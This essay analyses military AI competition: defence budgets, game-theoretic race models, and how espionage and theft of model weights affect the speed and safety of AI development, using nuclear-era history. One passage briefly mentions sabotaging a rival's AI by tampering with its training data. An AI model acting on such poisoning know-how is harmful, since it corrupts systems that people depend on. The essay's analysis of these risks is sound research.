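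Wars like Ukraine's also put pressure on countries that aren't fighting, because those countries can see which weapons work. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars probably speed up competition in military AI by demonstrating and spreading new systems. They stress that such judgements cover the direction of an effect, not its size.

States might hold back on military AI because their officers distrust it. Scharre says American officers want humans to stay in control because they know that AI makes mistakes. But in the 80,000 Hours transcript, he also repeats a question from Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made worse decisions but made them faster. An army could feel forced to copy such a system even if it thought the system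 was a bad idea.

### Does the spending look like an arms race?

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for the competition between the United States and China. In 2025 he noted that AI accounted for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget, and he called the rivalry an "adoption competition" between two large organisations. Leaders who believed that AI would decide the next war would probably spend more on it.

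The budget request for 2027 is much more like an arms race. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists these items under new technology and autonomy:

| Item | Request, in billions of dollars | Share of the $1,450 billion total |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing | 46.0 | 3.2% |
| Secret "AI-enabled deterrence" projects | 2.4 | 0.2% |
| Extra money for the AI strategy's leading projects | 0.5 | under 0.1% |
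| Drones and defences against drones | 53.6 | 3.7% |
| Total | 102.5 | 7.1% |

The items labelled as AI add up to about 3.4 percent of the request, more than three times Scharre's figure. Drone spending is rising even faster. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that a Pentagon office called the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million and would get $54.6 billion under the 2027 plan, over 240 times as much.

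The yearly effort is smaller than these numbers suggest. According to MeriTalk, the $46 billion for AI computing covers several years. The drone item includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack, but only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", or drones that work together.

Congress may also refuse most of the money. The whole $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package that Republicans planned to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. On 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not work, though he still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion for defence by other means (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*). Rainey (2026), in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget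 Request*, reports that defence officials and congressional staff were working on a budget closer to $1.1 trillion. A Senate committee has drafted a bill of about that size, with $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*).

Congress may still worry about falling behind. The senators prefer ordinary annual spending to a one-off package, and some House Republicans object to the administration's foreign policy. But their objections show a weakness in the claim that no state "will accept" weaker AI. People within a state want different things, and a government convinced it must race still needs legislators to vote for the funding.

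AI's share of the defence budget is also a poor measure of the effort, because companies pay for most of the research. Hegseth's strategy relies on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI. Subscriptions from millions of office workers help fund better language models that armies can also use, whereas a navy has to pay for a better warship itself. China does not publish a figure for military AI, and its visible contracts are too small a part of the total to provide a reliable estimate. Outsiders therefore cannot show that either country's spending rises when the other's does, which is what "arms race" usually means.

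Scharre's term better fits the evidence on the United States and China, and Hegseth partly agrees with him in substance. When he announced the new command, Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need to adapt, not that "one type of drone wins wars", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. "Arms race" fairly describes Russia and Ukraine, where each army changes its drones within weeks to beat the other's latest defences.

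Calling the competition a "race" may have consequences. In Foreign Affairs' *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to use unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* makes the same argument and recalls American fears of Soviet superiority in the late 1950s. Those fears are good evidence that a country can arm against a lead that doesn't exist. It is harder to show that the word "race" has the same effect today, because governments also see drones killing soldiers.

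Officials use talk of a race to ask for money. On 5 December, six days before a deadline for funding the government, Hegseth urged Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. He may have meant only AI, since ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

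### Does lagging cost more than building?

Hegseth's strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. He gives no estimate of either risk, and which is greater must depend on the system. A navy could lose a fleet if its defence against drone swarms arrives late, whereas a late logistics program costs some money.

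National security officials may also see the dangers of falling behind more clearly than the dangers of building military AI. Scharre told TIME that the security establishment tends to put staying ahead of competitors first, and that his own worry about accidents is a minority view there. An official can more easily imagine an inquiry into how slow adoption lost a war than the damage a hastily adopted system might do.

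The political scientist James Fearon offers a strong reason to think that lagging would not be a catastrophe for countries with nuclear weapons. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection about AI that could match people at most valuable tasks. Fearon argues that even such AI would not let a country reliably destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop every missile in a retaliatory one. Nobody could rehearse either operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep key systems off any network. A state with far better AI therefore still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

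This limits what the United States, China or Russia could lose by having second-rate AI, but not what Ukraine could lose, since it has no nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers could still lose a lot, such as ships, allies or a war far from home. Leaders also may not believe Fearon. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do. A government that wrongly feared losing its nuclear deterrent might attack first.

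Besides costing money, building military AI is risky because a hurried state may field systems it has not tested properly. Sarah Kreps and her colleagues disagree about whether speed is the main problem. Miles Brundage thinks competition pushes companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time would be a long period of uncertainty before powerful AI arrived, when states could easily misjudge each other. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer, in her view. Her argument depends on openness, but military AI programmes are not very open.

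### The security dilemma

States can end up competing even if none of them wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. When one state arms to protect itself, its rival can't be sure that the weapons are only for protection, so it arms too. Both spend money and end up feeling less safe.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the two kinds hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, write that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A Chinese analyst looking at a new Pentagon data centre can't know whether it will plan deliveries or choose targets.

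Whether AI makes attacking easier depends on the kind of war. Scharre thinks drones have helped to freeze the front in Ukraine, because neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. Attacking is easier in hacking, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw while the defender has to fix them all. The security dilemma should therefore be more severe for AI hacking tools than for battlefield drones.

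### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows when restraint makes sense. Suppose two states each choose whether to build advanced military AI or hold back. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state, and the other faces the same numbers.

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
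| Build | 4 | 2 |

Building gives the state a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Building is better either way, so both states build and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by building.

Now suppose that building alone is worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because the AI is dangerous even to its owner.

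| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The best choice now depends on what the rival does. Let *p* be the probability that it holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

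$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A state that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to hold back expects a payoff of 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from building, so it should hold back. If it thinks the chance is only 50 percent, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from building, so it should build. Two peaceful states that suspect each other could therefore both build and regret it.

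If nuclear weapons protect a state that falls behind, as Fearon argues, holding back alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. In the stag hunt, restraint is then the better choice when the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back, so a state can hold back with less trust in its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, building remains the better choice, since it is still worth 2 against a rival that builds.

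To tell which game two states are playing, we have to look at what they want rather than what they spend, because both sides may build in either game. Most of the evidence about what they want fits the prisoner's dilemma. Hegseth's stated aim is "Military AI Dominance", and he told a defence forum in California that American troops should never enter a fair fight. He seems to value being ahead more than a balance in which nobody builds. China's goal of world leadership in AI suggests a similar preference, though it was not specifically military. Russia and Ukraine are at war, and each would gladly keep improving its drones while the other stopped.

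Some critics think leaders have misjudged the payoffs. A 2023 essay in TIME argued that AI differs from a classic arms race because advanced AI itself might win, in which case rushing would be the losing move. This is a reason to treat the most powerful future systems as a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if the others do too. The argument hardly applies to a drone that follows a truck for 500 metres.

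AI in the control of nuclear weapons is a better present-day candidate. A state would gain little by being the only one to let a machine decide whether to launch, and it could lose everything if the machine made a mistake. The Straits Times reports that Chinese and American security experts have called for guardrails on this use of AI, though they do not speak for their governments.

Real states also make these choices year after year, so even in a prisoner's dilemma, a state may hold back if it expects its rival to answer any build-up with one of its own, provided each can see what the other is doing.

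## Does spying speed up the race or slow it down?

Spying can speed up the race or slow it down. It usually helps the state that is behind to catch up, because it supplies work that the rival has already done. Its effect on the state in front is harder to predict. A government whose spies report that the rival is weaker than it feared can slow down with less risk, but in the best-known cases from the nuclear age, governments got such news and kept building.

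Spying affects a race in three ways. Theft narrows the lead. Information about a rival's progress changes how hard each side thinks it has to try. And a state that catches a spy may become more hostile, so that losing to the spy's employer seems worse. These effects don't always occur together. Copying a drone vision kit narrows the lead but doesn't reveal how well the victim's army uses its drones. A stolen test report reveals how good the drones are but is little help in building one. If nobody notices a theft, the victim doesn't become more hostile and keeps planning as if it still had its old lead.

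### A model in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later studies have extended. The race is to build the first very powerful AI, not drones or targeting software. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

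A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable *e* measures enmity. When it is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

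$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{that is, } s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the safety level is 0.4. If the follower steals enough to cut the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. The race also gets faster, because the leader has given up precautions for speed.

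In this model, theft does no harm if the lead is big enough. With the same enmity, a leader whose advantage shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6 can still choose total safety. Theft is dangerous when the race is already close. Most estimates put American AI companies only a few months ahead of Chinese ones, which sounds close, but nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units or measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing.

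If a quarrel over the theft raises enmity on both sides from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level drops again, from 0.2 to 0.125. In the calculation above, only the follower's enmity causes this drop, because the leader is trying to keep the follower from gambling. But a spy scandal mainly angers the victim, which is normally the leader. The scandal would make the leader less careful only if the thief also became more hostile, perhaps because the victim answered with sanctions.

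### When more knowledge raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result concerns information. They compared a race in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, with one in which each team knows only its own and one in which everybody knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
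|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Two teams that each know only their own capability could learn each other's by spying. This doubles the danger when µ is 3, meaning that capability counts for much more than corner-cutting, but lowers it when µ is 0.5. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger grows the more teams know is therefore too strong, though a later part of the paper makes the exception clear.

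The formulas also show why µ matters so much. When it is at least 1 + *e*, the chances of disaster with private and with shared knowledge are

$$P_{\text{private}} = \frac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2}, \qquad P_{\text{shared}} = \frac{e}{\mu} - \frac{e^2}{3\mu^2}.$$

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner can be reckless only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. When each team also knows the other's capability, the leader takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind, however capable they both are. When µ is large, the two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

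Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up for two states but dropped the assumption that the best score always wins. In their version, luck matters too. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of beating its rival is

$$\Pr(\text{state 1 wins}) = \frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}.$$

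The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, or how much a small advantage matters. A state that is 0.1 ahead in *k* wins about 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 10 and 99 percent if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches its value in the older model, which is the leader's lead divided by enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.9, this reverses when *m* is about 6, where a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so even states that know they are level have little reason to do it. A state that learns it is far behind may also try less hard. The older model leaves out luck, so it fits only the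 most decisive races, and even there the result depends on enmity and µ.

Today's military AI race looks much closer to the kind in which a small lead is not decisive. A somewhat better vision model helps a drone force, but factories, training and crew skill can matter more. Spying that only reveals a rival's progress should therefore be more likely to slow the race than to speed it up. Superintelligence might be different if a lead of a few weeks did decide who dominates the world.

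In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's technology cause one too, safety fell overall, because each state benefited less from its own care. Military AI resembles this case, since the army with worse AI still fields it. A theft that lets a second state deploy a dangerous system early could add to the risk even if the leader didn't react.

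Researchers also disagree about the effect of a narrower lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study states that can delay using a technology until they understand it better. If hostility is moderate, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up, so theft could increase the danger. But if hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable, it may use a risky version while still behind, because it would probably lose otherwise. Catching up would make it more willing to wait, so theft could reduce the danger. Researchers disagree less about hostility, which doesn't make states more careful in any of these three models.

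Theft can also bring in competitors that would otherwise have stayed out. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies racing to build AI that could match people at most tasks. In their model, when the same resources are split among more companies, the companies devote a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues fix what each side knows at the start and leave espionage to future research. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they also give both sides the same kind of knowledge, but in real spying one state often sees far more than the other.

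### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more, but raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

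The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction. In a further analysis of 338 participants, players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. There is weaker evidence for the idea behind the paper's title, that falling behind made players reckless. When both players had just chosen the safe option, those further ahead were less likely to take a risk, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

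Players could see each other's choices, so the experiment tested a race without secrets. If states behave like these players, a spy's report that the rival is skipping safety tests could do more harm than a report that the rival is ahead. But ministries may not behave like volunteers in an experiment, and the setback in this game hit only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster might hit everyone.

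### The fear of a German bomb

During the Second World War, the United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not close to building one. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission, the splitting of atoms that powers a nuclear bomb, and by the spring of 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. But in 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken races. That September, the American project got top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves. The project spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years as over the previous three.

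In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) finds it surprising that the Americans and the British seem to have spied very little on the German project for most of the war, given how much they feared a German bomb. They did know that Germany's reactor research used heavy water from a plant in Norway, and they slowed the project by repeatedly sabotaging the plant before they learned how far behind Germany was.

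The Americans learned how far Germany was from a bomb through the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. In November 1944 the mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. In April 1945 it found a small experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The Germans had not tried an efficient reactor layout until that February, and they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

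The news from Strasbourg did not stop the American project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, asked to leave because he had joined only out of fear of a German bomb. Very few of his colleagues did the same. Albert Einstein, who in 1939 had alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, said after the war that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him to show how uncertainty can drive a race.

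Better spying on Germany in 1942 might have made more difference to the American bomb project than Alsos did in 1944. By late 1944 the United States had built its huge plants and was close to a weapon it could use against Japan. In 1942 it had spent very little, and the scientists' main argument for the bomb was still that Germany might build one first. But a spy would have had to show that Germany had no large secret project anywhere, and few governments would have risked losing a world war by trusting such a report.

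### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is the clearest case of a theft that narrowed a lead. The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first nuclear test in August 1949. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not an American trick.

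Espionage also helped Soviet physicists correct a mistake. According to Ord, they had considered only reactors in which uranium was evenly mixed with another material, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium, which was extremely hard to make. In 1943 they learned through spying that the Americans and British were working with natural uranium. They thought again and almost immediately found a layout that worked, even before they knew how their rivals did it.

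Historians generally accept that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without spies, and estimates of the time spying saved range from about one to three years. Michael Gordin questions whether it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he grants that it removed a lot of uncertainty. Checking a working design is normally easier than inventing one, so spying probably saved some time.

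Public proof did more than secret information to make Stalin spend more on a bomb. He approved a nuclear project in 1942, but it had only about 20 scientists the following year. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) argues that although Stalin already knew of the American project, the bombing of Hiroshima affected him profoundly and made him massively increase the effort. Leaders may distrust their spies or suspect disinformation, but they have little reason to doubt the destruction of a city. American secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue, because they guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals.

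The spying affected the American side only later, because Washington didn't know how much the Soviets had stolen. The Soviet test surprised American intelligence, which had thought 1953 a more likely date. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. That same month, President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, mainly in response to the Soviet test. The theft therefore sped up the American programme mostly by helping the Soviets build their own bomb.

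The discovery of spies may also have made cooperation harder. In 1946, as governments were discussing whether to put nuclear weapons under international control, the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for Moscow. That may have lowered the chances of an agreement, but the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of other reasons to distrust each other.

### The bomber and missile gaps

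In the 1950s Americans twice overestimated Soviet weapons, and better intelligence corrected the estimates both times. The first scare, the "bomber gap", began after the Soviet Union displayed new long-range bombers in the mid-1950s. The American air force expected the Soviets to have hundreds of them within a few years, and Congress voted extra money for American bombers. From 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than the air force had predicted.

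The "missile gap" followed. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". By 1957 the American air force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But the Soviet Union decided against a large build-up in 1958, according to *Are you really in a race?*. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4 when Washington discovered its mistake in 1961.

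Emery-Xu and colleagues think Moscow exaggerated, hoping the Americans would give up a race they believed they were losing. Instead the Americans built faster. They might have built less if Khrushchev had revealed his true numbers, but that would also have shown how vulnerable he was. A state that is behind has good reason to hide it, so its rival may have to rely on spies to find out. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that a better assessment of the intelligence could have delayed these missiles, and that the American army and navy had doubted the gap, but nobody acted on their dissent.

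Spy satellites had shown by about 1961 that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in intercontinental missiles, but this did not reverse the American build-up. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of them. Correct information may prevent a build-up if it arrives early, but it is much less likely to stop one once the factories are running and the armed forces and politicians have their own reasons to want the weapons.

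Information can also start a race when the rival turns out to be stronger than expected. President Eisenhower did not treat America's first satellite as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States put its own satellite into orbit less than four months later. Sputnik's launch was public, but a secret report that it was about to happen might have had a similar effect if Eisenhower had believed it.

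### Is the case against spying convincing?

The models and the nuclear history can support a general case against spying on AI. Espionage narrows the lead, gives rivals more information about each other and raises hostility when discovered. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of these can make a disaster more likely. Someone worried mainly about AI accidents would then want less spying by any side.

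Some works on AI also treat a lead as protective in the same way. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, an essay urging American laboratories to tighten their security, calls a healthy lead the "necessary buffer" for getting safety right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a leader could lose a substantial part of its lead to thefts less ambitious than stealing a model's weights. But while a lead gives a company or an army time to work on safety, it may use that time to get further ahead instead, as the United States did with its missiles.

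A leading state also has to know that it is ahead. Without any spying, a cautious government might assume that its rival was at least level and spend as little time on safety as it could justify. Public announcements are a poor substitute for spying on secret military systems, because a government has little reason to believe what a rival says about them. Released commercial models are easier to judge, since anyone can test them and learn roughly what they can do, even if the methods behind them stay secret. Without reliable information about military systems, governments might act on rumours. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the mere belief that a rival is months from a breakthrough could destabilise international relations.

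The effect on hostility may be small as well. Even allies spy on each other, and governments expect their rivals to do it. President Trump's casual response to the December 2026 breaches gives little sign that they changed his view of China. An unexpected spy in a very sensitive post would probably provoke more anger. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of weights or secret methods was among the most common events in all the AI race games it covers. It describes such thefts as one of the most likely triggers of a major war late in a race. Games like these show what players and organisers find plausible, which may not be what governments would do.

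A more serious problem is that states in the models can choose only how careful to be. A frightened state could also cut off its rival's chip supply, sabotage its project or attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats espionage as the first step towards sabotage. Once spies know what to target, an insider could tamper with an AI model's training data, or hackers could quietly disrupt the training so that the finished model performs poorly. Such spying would slow the race, at least until the victim found out.

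*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. Rivals may keep pace if they can spy on it, but if they can't, they may fear the result enough to use force. A state would also gain less from being first if its rival could spy well enough to copy the result soon afterwards. That is a reason to hurry less, but a government already racing might instead speed up to finish before the next theft.

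### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Learning that a rival's military AI is weak can slow a government's weapons purchases much more easily than the development of the models behind those weapons. If American spies found that China's military AI was poor, the Pentagon would have a reason to buy less, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep racing each other because they compete for customers as well as for military contracts. Companies pay for most AI research, whereas a single government paid for the Manhattan Project and could have stopped it.

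Reassuring intelligence is also harder to get about AI than about missiles. A satellite could count missiles without revealing how to build one, but a spy who can test a model can probably steal it too, as Arnold pointed out. This makes it hard to separate spying that might slow the race by reassuring a country from theft that helps it catch up.

Military AI has no clear finish line like a successful test in the nuclear race, because armies keep replacing their models and opponents keep adapting to them. A stolen drone model may be out of date within weeks, so the country that stole it has to keep stealing to keep up. This gives the leader a chance to recover its lead, which the United States could not do once the Soviet Union had a working bomb.

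But a single theft can close a gap much faster in AI than it could with the atomic bomb. After stealing the bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and chemical plants. According to Ord, Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, accounted for about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the two main sites for producing uranium and plutonium accounted for about 80 percent. A state that steals a frontier model's weights skips training, which is among the most expensive steps, and can run the model as soon as it has enough suitable chips.

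## What can a state do with stolen military AI?

A state that steals a rival's military AI can copy it for its own forces or study it to learn how to defeat it. Copying helps most when the thief already has good engineers, suitable chips and its own data, and the copy soon falls behind unless the thief can improve it. Defeating a system can take much less. Knowing what data a model was trained on, or what it has trouble detecting, may be enough, although most measured results come from laboratories.

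### What a copier still needs

A thief who has a model's weights needs hardware to run them. A language model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. But to answer questions quickly, the model has to fit in the memory of specialised chips. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, can just hold it, and they fit in one server. One server might be enough for a small planning staff, but a system with as many users as Maven would need far more. A drone's vision model runs on a cheap chip, but engineers usually convert it to suit a particular type of chip. A thief with a different type has to convert it again, and it may then run too slowly to follow a moving truck.

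The thief also needs data from its own sensors, because a model can fail on images that differ only slightly from those it was trained on. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for finding surface-to-surface missiles. It was trained on images from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. On images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence scores suggested 90 percent. The Air Force had this trouble with its own program, and a foreign state's sensors would probably differ more from the one used in training.

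A stolen model may be trained to find the wrong targets. Ukrainian drone models were trained to recognise Russian equipment, so if Russia stole one, its engineers would have to retrain it on Ukrainian vehicles. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so a hastily adapted copy could guide a Russian drone into a Russian tank.

Then the thief has to make the model work with the systems around it. Even ZIR's makers need weeks to do this for a new drone, and a thief would lack their experience. Users also need training, and a thief can't ask the maker for help. The NSA has some of the world's most skilled hackers, yet it reportedly relies on Anthropic's engineers to adapt Mythos.

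### Why stolen designs disappointed China

The history of other weapons suggests that these obstacles can delay a copier by many years. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares Germany's quick success in copying a British battleship with China's long struggle to copy an American fighter.

In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than ten years' experience of building modern warships, and the admiral in charge resisted bigger and more expensive designs. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years, because the technology was simple enough for its industry to adapt what it already knew. Krupp applied its knowledge of steel to the armour, and the chemical industry helped to make better shells.

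China had much more help in trying to match the F-22, America's stealth fighter. In three break-ins between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers accessed about 50 terabytes of Pentagon data, including stealth fighter designs. China also obtained the wreck of an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies, and bought foreign engines to study. Yet its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, about 20 years after the project began. It had weak engines, and radar could detect it too easily from the side and rear. The F-22 had also taken about 20 years, so China saved little time, but it did save some money. The article gives estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, a saving of 16 to 30 percent, though Gilli and Gilli write 14 to 20 percent.

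One explanation for the delay is that a copier may lack the industry it needs. Soviet spies once learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. Another is that some of the necessary knowledge has never been written down. The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because few records survived and almost all the experts had left. Recovering it took ten years and more than $90 million. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, an American fighter, so a defector could bring only a fraction of what they knew.

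The two cases may not be a fair comparison. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) notes that Britain built *Dreadnought* largely by rearranging existing technology, whereas stealth depended on new research. Precision-guided weapons also combine existing parts, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) adds that China's place in global supply chains and universities gives it access to technology that Soviet spies struggled to find. China has also built J-20s in large numbers since 2019, many with Chinese engines, so the obstacles delayed it but did not stop it.

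Theft may help a country most when it has nearly finished copying a technology. In The Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli noted that engineers on the F-117, a stealth aircraft, thought the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost. A country at that stage might need only one stolen detail, such as how to produce a certain material.

### How much theft has saved

Soviet physicists could use what their spies sent because they already had a research programme, and the intelligence saved them an estimated one to three years on the atomic bomb. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), the spy Klaus Fuchs explained implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates, and supplied a sketch of the American bomb with important dimensions.

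The best measurement of the value of industrial spying comes from East Germany. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the country's security ministry, kept a database of the information that informants sent from the West. The database is valuable largely because it is complete, including thefts that nobody in the West noticed. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to study how spying from 1970 to 1989 affected the productivity gap between East and West Germany. Productivity here means how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

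Glitz and Meyersson used keywords such as "microelectronics" to match 151,627 items in the database to 16 industries, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). They then compared how much stolen information an industry had received, relative to its size, with how its productivity gap changed over the next three years. They controlled for the initial gap and for each side's patents, as a measure of its own research.

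East German industries that received more stolen information caught up with West Germany faster. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) puts the effect at 7.3 percentage points for an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in the flow of information. Without spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War, which means spying raised East German productivity by about 15 percent, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The exact size is uncertain, since a 2017 draft by Glitz and Meyersson put the effect at less than half as much.

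Industries might have caught up for other reasons, with the Stasi sending its spies where progress was likely. The draft tested this by looking at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. The estimated benefit of spying became larger, when it should have become smaller if the Stasi had just picked promising industries. Stasi information also had no clear link to how 17 of 18 other Western countries performed against West Germany, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

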